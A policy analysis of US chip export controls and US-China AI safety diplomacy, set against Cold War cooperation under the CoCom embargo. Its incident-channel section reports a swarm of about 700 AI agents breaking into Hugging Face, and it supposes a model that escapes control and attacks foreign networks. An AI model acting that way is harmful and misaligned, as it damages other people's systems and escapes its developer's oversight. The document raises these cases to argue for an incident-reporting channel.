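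Others reject the trade on principle. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) argues that "chips for safety" should be refused, as it was in 2024. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* maintains that governments historically never treated export controls as bargaining chips, which overstates the record. Carter's refusal of the TASS computer and the halt to CoCom exceptions after the invasion of Afghanistan were both licensing decisions made in response to Soviet conduct that had little to do with the computers.

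Beijing may want a limit on American restrictions more than it wants chips. In Hass and Chan's interview *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Kyle Chan suggested before the May summit that Xi might seek some assurance that the restrictions would not keep growing into wider containment. Washington would give up less by offering this than by offering hardware, and could take it back more easily.

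### A worked exchange

Suppose the United States ships China a large quantity of advanced chips, and in return China promises to test its most capable models before release and to withhold the weights of dangerous ones. The chips are worth 10 to China, and the United States loses 5 in advantage by shipping them. The promise is worth 10 to the United States, and China loses 5 by keeping it, after counting the safety China gains. These payoffs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

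| Outcome (illustrative payoffs) | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 |
| All chips shipped, promise kept | 5 | 5 |
| All chips shipped, promise abandoned | −5 | 10 |
| One-fifth of the chips shipped, promise then abandoned | −1 | 2 |

The United States moves first by shipping chips in return for a promise from China. Once the chips arrive, China gets a payoff of 5 if it keeps the promise and 10 if it breaks it. American officials can foresee this, so they don't ship, and both countries get nothing when they could have had 5 each. This can happen even if China is no less honest than other countries, because it can still withdraw its promise after the United States has shipped chips it can't recall. If China moved first, it would face the same problem, because it would have to trust a government that banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed the ban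 in July.

Now suppose the United States divides the shipment into five batches. Each batch is a gain of 2 for China and a loss of 1 for the United States. Keeping the promise until the next batch is a loss of 1 for China and a gain of 2 for the United States. If China quits after the first batch, the United States has lost 1 instead of 5. But if the number of batches is fixed, China would have no reason to keep the promise after the fifth. Foreseeing this, Washington would withhold the fifth batch, which gives China a reason to quit after the fourth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier batch, back to the first.

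Leaving the end open avoids this. If each round has a four-in-five chance of being followed by another, the exchange lasts five rounds on average, and China can expect 5 from keeping its promise, against 2 from taking the first batch and quitting. With these payoffs, China does better by keeping its promise as long as it expects more than two rounds. If Chinese chips improve until an American batch is worth only 1.5, it has to expect more than three. The exchange therefore depends heavily on Beijing's confidence that deliveries will continue, and Chatham House describes recent American chip policy as "inconsistent and mercurial".

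All of this assumes that Washington would notice a broken promise. Anyone can see an open-weight release, but skipped or faked tests are much easier to hide. If China cheated secretly, it would gain 2 a round instead of 1 for as long as the batches kept coming. To remove the temptation, inspection has to halve the expected length of the exchange for a cheat, from five rounds to two and a half. A one-in-four chance of catching the cheating in each round is enough, because it lowers the chance of another round from 0.8 to 0.6. Fairly weak inspection can therefore work when there are deliveries left to cancel. With a single shipment, even perfect inspection would achieve little, because China would already have the chips when Washington learned of the cheating.

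Batches would work less neatly in practice. China would keep every chip it received, so it might need the next batch less, and one large batch might be enough to train a dangerous model. Inspecting how China used the chips would be a separate problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) judges even the existing licence conditions on H200s hard to audit or enforce once the chips are in China.

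Renting out computing power would solve more of the problem than staged chip deliveries, because Washington could cut off access in a crisis. A decision to stop exporting chips takes a few years to have its full effect, McGuire notes in the CFR debate. Since November 2026, data centres anywhere in the world have needed an American licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Washington could grant such licences in stages and revoke them if China broke its commitments, though cloud companies would still have to know which of their customers were Chinese. The Chinese government, which is already refusing H200s, may also not want its AI companies to depend on computing power that Washington could cut off.

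### Where the two cases part

People who would keep the controls and people who would loosen or trade them mostly agree that the United States and China should talk, but they disagree about three things that evidence can help settle.

Commentators disagree about whether denying a rival technology drives it away from safety talks. Sheehan expects each country to keep protecting itself whatever the other does, and McGuire expects pressure to eventually bring China into talks. Triolo expects it to keep China away. Mallaby thinks talks can start under the controls but doubts they will get far.

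The case for the controls depends on whether they stay effective long enough to outweigh the harm they do, including lost sales, Chinese retaliation and any safety cooperation they prevent. A control that leaks badly within a few years could still be worthwhile if those years matter enough, and Amodei believes roughly this. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, found that the shortage of computing power was real and that Chinese developers were adapting around it, so both supporters and critics of the controls can cite it.

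If exceptions to the controls can let safety work through while holding capability back, Washington needs neither to lift the controls nor to give up on sharing protective technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most such techniques on their own, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter and that nontechnical cooperation is less risky. Singer would let experts from the two countries discuss how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. But he would not let them share their methods for getting sensitive data out of a model, or the specialist biological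 knowledge that developers put into one.

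## Safety cooperation between Washington and Moscow under the embargo

While CoCom's embargo was in force, Washington and Moscow set up a crisis line, promised to warn each other of nuclear accidents, docked their spacecraft and eventually measured each other's nuclear explosions. An embargo therefore doesn't rule out safety cooperation. But much of this happened during the détente of the 1970s, when Washington was also loosening the embargo. The early 1960s and the years from 1980 to 1984 are better tests of whether denying a rival technology drives it away from safety cooperation, because controls were tight and relations were bad.

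### The hotline

In the early 1960s even small sales to the Soviet bloc drew complaints in Washington. *Export of Strategic Materials*, a U.S. Senate hearing record, includes a protest that American companies had shipped the bloc about $1.5 million of sheet steel and $1.1 million of industrial machinery in 1961, despite three American laws and CoCom. The Cuban missile crisis followed in October 1962. Eight months later, on 20 June 1963, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct line between them.

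The hotline used teleprinters, not telephones. In their *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), the US and Soviet governments agreed to give each other four sets of telegraph equipment, so that Moscow could write in Russian and Washington in English. The United States also agreed to sell the Soviet Union four sets of encoding equipment at cost, with a year's supply of spare parts, special tools, test equipment and technical manuals.

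According to Crypto Museum's *ETCRRM*, an Oslo company developed the encoding machine around 1953 for Norway's armed forces and NATO. The United States sold the Soviet Union this machine even though NATO's military leadership had cleared it for messages of all classifications, including the most secret, in *Approval of Electronic Mixer ETCRRM and SECAN Memorandum No. 2* (1954).

A Soviet engineer could take the machine apart without learning how to read NATO's messages, because the secrecy came entirely from a paper tape. The machine combined each character of a message with a random character from the tape, and the machine at the other end used an identical tape to recover the message. Operators used each tape only once. Each government made the tapes for its own outgoing messages and passed copies to the other side through the embassies, and neither had to reveal how it designed its other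 codes.

The 1984 hotline upgrade is a harder test because CoCom's no-exceptions policy towards the Soviet Union was then in force. President Reagan proposed adding fax machines to the hotline in May 1983, and talks opened in Moscow in August. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and in November Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe. The hotline negotiators still met in Washington in January 1984, and the two sides signed an agreement on 17 July. Reagan called it "a modest but positive step" (Reagan Library, 1984).

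Five days earlier, CoCom had concluded a new pact on computers. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc* (1984) reported that the allies would ban exports of the designs and know-how for making computers, but allow sales of somewhat more powerful finished machines and stop controlling most popular personal computers. Another news report, *Allies Agree to Restrict Computer Sales to East Bloc*, describes a four-year ban on selling the bloc highly sophisticated telecommunications switching equipment. Washington was thus tightening controls on communications exports to the Soviets in the same week that it promised Moscow new communications equipment.

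The U.S. State Department's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) lists that equipment. The United States would supply fax machines, disk drives, operators' terminals, spare parts and security devices, and the Soviet Union would pay for them. In each security device, a microprocessor mixed the fax signal with random data from an ordinary floppy disk, much as the 1963 machine had used paper tape. The device again revealed little about other American codes. The United States would also provide the random data for both sides until Soviet technicians could make their own.

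It is unclear whether anyone needed an export licence. Neither hotline agreement mentions one or refers to CoCom. *Public Law 99-85* (U.S. Congress, 1985) authorised the Pentagon to supply the 1984 equipment at cost, but it does not mention licensing either. American rules normally treated cipher devices as arms, so it would be surprising if no official had raised the question. Perhaps Washington treated the transfer as government business, outside the commercial licensing system. If the devices were on CoCom's lists, either the allies waived their no-exceptions policy or the United States went ahead without asking them.

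The hotline's fax link began working in 1986, three years after Reagan proposed it. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 186* (1985) ordered a continuing review to keep the hotline's technology modern. The directive thus committed the United States to considering further upgrades for a Soviet terminal that depended on American electronics, even if the embargo tightened.

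### Détente and the breaks that followed

The hotline could carry a warning, but the 1963 agreement didn't say when either side had to send one. In September 1971 the two governments signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to warn the other at once if an accident or unauthorised act might set off a nuclear weapon, or if its early-warning system detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of war. Each also promised to announce test launches of missiles that would fly beyond its territory towards the other. No equipment changed hands, so CoCom had nothing to license. The agreement left each country to improve its own safeguards "as it deems necessary", which is close to what Sheehan now proposes for AI.

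By then the embargo was loosening. The Heritage Foundation's *Staunching the Technology Flow to Moscow*, which argued for tighter controls, says détente led Washington to relax both its export laws and the way officials applied them. But a directive published by the U.S. State Department still required officials to review each sale of a computer above a set capacity and approve only clearly peaceful uses.

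The best-known cooperation of the period was Apollo-Soyuz, in which American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit in July 1975. President Nixon and Premier Kosygin had agreed to the mission in May 1972. It was partly ceremonial, but it also had a safety purpose, since spacecraft that could dock with each other might one day rescue each other's crews. Engineers exchanged drawings and agreed on a common docking mechanism, but each country built its own. Apart from a radio that each side supplied for the other's craft, little hardware had to change hands permanently, although the engineers learned a good deal about each other's spacecraft and working methods. It is unclear whether the radios or drawings needed a licence.

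Apollo-Soyuz can't show that this kind of work would survive a strict embargo, because better relations had produced both the mission and the looser controls. The period after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 is more informative. President Carter responded by suspending licences for advanced technology and cutting back scientific exchanges. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, says the administration also broke off talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, notes that every administration from Eisenhower's to Carter's had sought such a ban.

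Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981. Reagan blamed Moscow, suspended high-technology licences again and refused to renew agreements on science, energy and space. The agreement behind Apollo-Soyuz lapsed in 1982. The sanctions also led to a dispute that year with European allies over equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline.

In 1980 and 1982, it was mainly Washington that withdrew from cooperation with Moscow. It cut exports and exchanges together as a single punishment, but kept the hotline and the accident agreement. Critics of today's chip controls, by contrast, expect the country being denied technology to withdraw from safety work.

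### Seismic stations and the Joint Verification Experiment

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suspended nuclear testing in July 1985 and offered to accept verification of a ban. The Reagan administration didn't want a ban, so private scientists took up the offer. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the project was meant to show that verification was no obstacle to stopping tests.

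The American team needed an export licence for its instruments, and Cochran says it got one in "a little more than a week". The scientists reached Moscow on 4 July and had the first station running in Kazakhstan on 9 July. They started with seismometers and portable digital recorders, mostly on loan from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. Better equipment worth more than $600,000 followed, including a small computer for each station. Berger, Brune and colleagues report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that the stations were built to the specifications of a proposed worldwide network, so the technology was hardly secret.

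CoCom's no-exceptions policy still applied, so the quick licence suggests that the first instruments didn't need an exception. Cochran organised the project and was furious with the Reagan administration, so he had no reason to exaggerate how helpful its licensing officials were.

The stations mattered because the two countries disagreed about the size of past explosions. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials had accused Moscow of exceeding that limit. They estimated the size of a Soviet test from the strength of the seismic waves recorded at distant instruments. But the rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock under Kazakhstan does, so without a correction, a Soviet test looked larger than an American test of the same size.

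A station in Kazakhstan could help measure the correction. The US government knew the size of its own explosions, so it could compare that with the signal that arrived in Kazakhstan. Because the waves weaken by the same amount in either direction, the result would also help it interpret Soviet tests recorded in Nevada. Soviet scientists could use the same method to improve their estimates of the size of American tests. Cochran's preliminary data were consistent with Soviet compliance with the limit.

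Both governments made the work difficult. Soviet officials insisted on shutting the stations down around each Soviet test, and after the Soviet moratorium ended in February 1987 the stations were off about half the time. The United States let Soviet seismologists stay for only seven days and wouldn't let them visit the American sites unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of the CORRTEX measuring system. Cochran thought the administration was using the visitors for propaganda. The Soviet seismologists still couldn't work at the stations in Nevada, although the Americans had got their instruments into the Soviet Union within weeks.

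The US government preferred to check the 150-kiloton limit with CORRTEX, a method that measures how fast the shock wave spreads through the rock near the explosion. A larger explosion produces a faster wave. The measurement must be made within a few tens of metres of the explosion, so an inspector has to place equipment almost beside another country's nuclear device. Soviet officials objected that the method also depended on accurate information about the rock and the position of the measuring cable, which a cheating country could falsify.

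In 1988 the two governments tried both approaches in the Joint Verification Experiment. Under an agreement between them, Soviet scientists brought instruments to the Nevada test site to measure an American explosion on 17 August, and American scientists brought theirs to the test site in Kazakhstan to measure a Soviet one on 14 September. It is unclear whether CoCom had to approve the American equipment, but instruments that their owners operate and take home pose less risk than goods sold outright. The results helped negotiators finish new verification rules, and the 1974 treaty entered into force in December 1990.

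In a Russian history of the seismic project, Amramina and Pilipenko say stalled negotiations started moving again because the project found that the accusations against Moscow were mistaken. The finding probably helped, but Gorbachev wanted an agreement anyway. The project is clearer evidence that private scientists could keep some verification work going when their government wouldn't do it.

### After Chernobyl

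The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, a month before NRDC signed its agreement. Anderson reports in *U.S. Slow To Ease Export Controls On High-Tech Items* that within about a week of the explosion, Soviet contacts telephoned William Whittaker, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Whittaker's robots were already cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the callers wanted similar machines to protect Soviet workers from radiation. American export approval took six months. By then the cleanup was nearly over, and the robots never left the United States.

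This account comes from one magazine, and the robots might not have helped much. A West German robot that reached Chernobyl soon failed in the intense radiation. Still, the request is useful to compare with the seismic project, because both were made in the spring and early summer of 1986 for safety purposes. Licensing officials cleared familiar recording instruments in days but took half a year over advanced robots that were needed immediately.

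Exchanging information was easier. In September 1986 both countries signed an international convention that required governments to report nuclear accidents whose radiation might cross borders. In April 1988 they agreed to regular exchanges between their specialists on the safety of civilian reactors. These exchanges mainly involved sharing knowledge and built on a 1973 agreement on civilian nuclear energy that had survived the breaks of the early 1980s. CoCom controls again delayed work that required powerful computers, and Control Data waited nine months for its licence in 1990.

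### Coded locks for the Soviet Union, China and Pakistan

The most sensitive protective technology of the Cold War was probably the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. It blocks the circuit that arms the warhead until someone enters the right code, and some later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. President Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962.

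Washington wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks on its nuclear weapons too, because Americans would be the likely victims of a rogue Soviet commander. In December 1962, two months after the missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly to encourage Moscow to adopt something similar. The United States shared the idea but not the hardware, so it needed no export licence.

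In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares this with later cases and argues that the complexity of the technology matters as well as the politics. Soviet engineers could develop a simple lock from a general description. More advanced safety systems depend on practical knowledge that engineers gain by working together, and that collaboration requires trust and may expose the weapon's design.

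That problem arose with China in the 1990s, when Chinese scientists asked for help with the locks. The Clinton administration refused, fearing that helping would reveal too much about American warheads. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear sites and train staff but again held back the locks. Sharing them raised legal doubts because the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistani officials also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

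Ding also reports a fear that safer weapons would be kept at higher readiness. Experts believed that Pakistan stored its warheads in pieces or apart from its missiles, which made unauthorised use difficult. With reliable locks, its generals might feel safe keeping complete weapons ready to fire. If a lock halved the risk from each assembled weapon, for example, but the country then kept ten times as many assembled, the total risk would be five times as high. An AI safeguard could have a similar effect if it made a developer confident enough to release a much more dangerous model.

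The United States and China did cooperate on less sensitive nuclear work. In the 1990s, their nuclear laboratories ran a joint programme in which scientists worked on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, and in 1998 they demonstrated the methods together near Beijing. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for much of that decade, describes China in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) as a latecomer eager to learn from a far more advanced partner.

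In May 1999 a congressional committee under Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing American warhead designs, which China disputed. The programme collapsed around that time. CoCom had dissolved five years earlier, so a strict multilateral embargo can't explain the break. Once Congress believed that China was stealing weapon secrets, it was very hard to defend meetings between the two countries' weapons scientists, even on guarding nuclear material.

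The United States and China later resumed some cooperation, and in 2016 they opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) reports that strategic competition has since "derailed official engagement" on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026 in an unofficial dialogue that has run since 2018.

### Separating the embargo from détente

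The table sets each US-Soviet case beside the state of the embargo at the time.

| Case | What passed between the sides | State of the embargo | Licence or exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of coded locks, 1962 | Public description | Strict | None needed |
| Hotline, 1963 | Teleprinters, cipher machines | Strict | Agreement mentions none |
| Accident agreement, 1971 | Promises to give warning | Loosening | None needed |
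| Apollo-Soyuz, 1975 | Drawings, radios | Looser | Unclear |
| Hotline upgrade, 1984 | Fax machines, security devices | Very strict | Agreement and 1985 law mention none |
| Seismic stations, 1986 | Seismometers, recorders, later small computers | Very strict | Licence in just over a week |
| Robots for Chernobyl, 1986 | Nothing, in the end | Very strict | Approval after six months |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Access to test sites, measuring equipment | Still strict | Unclear |
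| Reactor safety exchanges, from 1988 | Expert knowledge, later computers | Strict, then easing | CoCom exception for the 1990 computers |

The general state of relations explains the rise and fall of cooperation better than the strictness of the embargo does. Cooperation recovered from 1986, after Gorbachev changed Soviet policy, even though CoCom kept its no-exceptions policy until 1989. Moscow also took part in both hotline agreements at times when it had many grievances.

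This doesn't prove that export controls are harmless to safety talks today. By 1963 the Soviet Union had been under the embargo for fourteen years and had built its economy and its weapons largely without Western technology. China could buy the best American AI chips until 2022, and a new restriction probably causes more resentment than an old one. The superpowers had just frightened each other badly over Cuba, whereas Washington and Beijing have had no comparable AI crisis. The Cold War record also can't show which projects Soviet or American scientists never proposed because they expected a refusal.

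Crisis communication held up best under strict export controls. Washington and Moscow set up the hotline and later improved it while the controls were in force, and when relations collapsed, neither side abandoned the 1971 promise to report accidents.

The exchange of risk assessments and test methods was more fragile. Washington let several scientific agreements lapse after Poland imposed martial law in 1981, and in 1986 it obstructed Soviet seismologists even after licensing their American colleagues' equipment for export. Private organisations could fill some of the gap, but they still needed visas and both governments' permission.

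Transfers of protective technology succeeded when the technology was simple or familiar, or when a general description was enough. The hotline's cipher equipment was a partial exception because it was sensitive, but its design protected each side's other secrets. The robots needed for Chernobyl were more advanced and were approved too late.

Washington and Moscow could agree to limits that each could verify from outside the other's territory. In August 1963, under a strict embargo, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could monitor from a distance. They did not agree to limits that required inspectors until relations thawed in the late 1980s. A cap on computing power for AI would probably require inspectors too.

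## Chip controls and safety talks between Washington and Beijing, 2024 to 2026

American chip controls and AI talks with China have overlapped only since late 2023, a short time compared with CoCom's four decades. But this period is more relevant to current policy because it involves the same two governments and the same technology. If denying technology drives a rival away from safety talks, China should have delayed, downgraded or cancelled talks after new restrictions.

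### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Washington tightened its chip rules in October 2023. Four weeks later, Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would hold their first talks on the risks of AI.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. A week earlier, the Commerce Department had revoked licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei, and on the day of the meeting Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors. China still attended. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council brought technical experts to discuss risks. Yang Tao led the Chinese side. He ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, and his job was to manage relations with the United States, not AI. The Chinese diplomats complained about the chip controls, which the American experts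 had no authority to change. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

McGuire takes the makeup of the Chinese delegation as evidence that Beijing wanted technology from the talks. But the choice of delegates may have been routine, since foreign ministries often handle the first meeting on a new subject. One meeting isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

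Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had suspended arms control talks with the United States in July, and they had not resumed. The statement did not define human control or include a way to check it.

Two weeks later, in early December, Washington tightened its chip controls again. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in chips, night-vision equipment and ammunition. China did not withdraw from the nuclear statement.

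### Minerals for chips in 2025

The two governments held no formal AI safety talks in 2025. The December 2024 restrictions may have contributed, but President Trump also took office in January with little interest in the subject, so the lack of talks is weak evidence on whether chip controls prevent safety cooperation.

In 2025 China used rare earths to put pressure on Washington. These metals are used in the strong magnets inside motors, missiles and many other products, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April it began to require export licences for seven of them in response to Trump's tariffs, and within weeks some carmakers had stopped production lines. Washington then restricted sales of chip-design software to China, and lifted the restriction in July after Beijing agreed to speed up rare-earth shipments.

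The same thing happened on a larger scale in the autumn. At the end of September, Washington extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October, China announced much broader rare-earth controls, which also covered some goods made abroad with Chinese material. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to suspend both measures for a year. China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*).

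Washington has already traded away some export controls in return for minerals. Stan describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing. This weakens Mallaby's proposal to trade the controls for a safety agreement, because Beijing has little reason to accept limits on its own AI in exchange for chips if it can win looser controls by allowing magnet exports. The bargain may also have protected the safety talks, though, because Beijing can stop foreign production lines by withholding minerals and so doesn't need to cancel a meeting about AI accidents to put pressure on Washington.

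### From the Beijing summit to the September agreement

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On the flight home he told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, and that Nvidia's H200 chips had also come up, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). Asked what kind of guardrails, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." The leaders discussed an official AI dialogue but didn't formalise it until September. Rare earths received little public attention at the summit, but Heidi Crebo-Rediker said in a CFR media briefing that the approaching end of the truce was "looming over the meetings". The Next Web noted that chips and rare earths were part of the same negotiation but "did not move together in Beijing".

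Relations over AI got worse. In June the US government issued an order on Anthropic's models. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing called the accusation groundless. Twelve days later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that the AI dialogue would continue. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Bessent had also proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but had not explained how it would work.

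On 24 September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, Trump said he expected no new AI guardrails. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also." During the same visit, Xi urged safeguards that would keep AI "under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump may have meant only that neither government wanted binding rules.

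The two governments announced their agreement at the end of the visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. The governments agreed to hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for all AI, and said both sides had agreed to the term. China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese text.

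The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces and extended the trade truce by two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the two sides were still working on American complaints about rare-earth supplies.

A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the two countries had already held the dialogue's first session during the latest round of trade talks, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The new arrangement avoids the mismatch in Geneva because senior economic officials run both delegations. But it also puts AI safety in the same talks as tariffs and the trade truce, which makes linkage easier. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to keep export controls off the AI dialogue's agenda. That will be hard when the officials in charge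 are also negotiating a truce under which both countries have suspended export controls.

### The incident channel

Commentators have compared the incident channel to the hotline of 1963. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel could be the first US-China mechanism made specifically for AI crises, and that it requires no strategic trust, only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable. Sun would want it to have named contacts, a scheme for classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. The September announcements included none of these. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Washington and Moscow had a similar gap after 1963, until they agreed in 1971 which nuclear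 accidents required a warning.

China hasn't always answered in a crisis. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, apparently by accident, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that a notification system would be easy to set up but doubted whether the two governments would use it well. Harjani added that the plan leaves out private companies, which build most of the systems likely to cause an incident.

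The chip controls might discourage China from using the channel. Suppose a Chinese company lost control of a model and the model began attacking foreign networks. An early warning would help American defenders, but it would also reveal how capable the model was, and American officials might ask which chips had trained it. If they could use the answer to justify another restriction, a Chinese official would have good reason to report late or say little. The United States also has reasons to hesitate. In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that developers use to share models. A prompt report to Beijing would have described an embarrassing failure at a leading American company. Each government could promise not to use incident reports in licensing or enforcement decisions, but the September texts on the channel contain no such promise.

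### Shenzhen, November 2026

In November, Washington tightened the controls three days before a meeting between the leaders, the closest thing yet to a test of whether controls and safety talks can coexist. Pressure to tighten them had grown after a reported scandal involving Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that the scandal had extinguished "already faint hopes" for cooperation on AI safety. *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) disagreed, reporting that technical discussions were due before the leaders met. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent gave a speech that week presenting the new dialogue as a way to protect both countries from AI's risks and prevent misunderstandings.

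On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted chip shipments to several countries and the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. China's Foreign Ministry promised "necessary measures" the next day. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that Beijing was deciding how strongly to retaliate. Beijing could easily restore its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony by letting the suspension lapse on 27 November. It is unclear whether Beijing did so.

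Xi nevertheless received Trump warmly. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The two leaders talked for about an hour on 19 November.

Bessent described the main result on television the following day. He said the presidents had agreed to keep people involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

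The broader version, which requires humans to take part in any military decision by AI, would ban a drone that chooses its own targets. The narrower version, which covers only the launch of major operations, would allow such drones once a commander had ordered the attack. It would barely constrain either country, because neither is likely to let software start a war without a human order. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

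Beijing's published accounts don't confirm Bessent's version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xi had said something similar in Washington eight weeks earlier. A longer Xinhua report in Chinese adds that Trump named "super intelligence", along with farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation. Neither account mentions military decisions. Chinese officials might accept what Bessent described, since it resembles the 2024 nuclear statement, but both governments publicly endorsed the wording in 2024.

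There is even less evidence for the reported "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "didn't get into the definition". Neither Xinhua account mentions guardrails. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that Trump also told Fox News that both leaders supported safety regulation and would work on reasonable rules. On the same day, he told the region's leaders that he opposed strong regulation of AI. His tone towards guardrails with China had softened since September, even as his government tightened the chip controls, but there were still no written terms to follow.

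It is also unclear whether the dialogue's November session took place. MacCarthy expected technical discussions before the summit, and on 17 November Stan still described the governments as "expected to hold" a first dialogue on AI safety. Neither Xinhua's accounts of the leaders' meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions a session, but officials could have met without publicity. A missed session would matter more than anything the leaders said to reporters, because the September agreement mostly promised regular technical meetings.

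The Shenzhen meeting shows that a major new control didn't stop Xi from seeing Trump. It is weaker evidence about the AI talks, because China would probably have gone ahead with the meeting even if it cared nothing about AI safety. Xi was hosting leaders from around the Pacific, and Ng describes the meeting as a chance for him to show that China could stay engaged with Washington while hosting a large regional gathering. A public quarrel would have undermined that. Xi also wanted to preserve the trade truce.

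### How China uses linkage

China has several times made cooperation on one issue depend on another. The table lists the main American actions, China's responses and their targets, and what happened to the safety talks.

| Date | American action | China's response | Safety talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Tightens chip rules | Protest | Leaders agree on AI talks four weeks later |
| May 2024 | Revokes Huawei licences, raises tariffs | Protest | Geneva meeting goes ahead, with no second round |
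| Up to July 2024 | Sells arms to Taiwan | Suspends nuclear arms talks | Leaders still issue the nuclear statement in November |
| December 2024 | Restricts memory chips, lists 140 companies | Bans exports of three metals | No formal AI talks in 2025, after a change of president |
| September 2025 | Extends Entity List to subsidiaries | Expands rare-earth controls | No AI talks under way |
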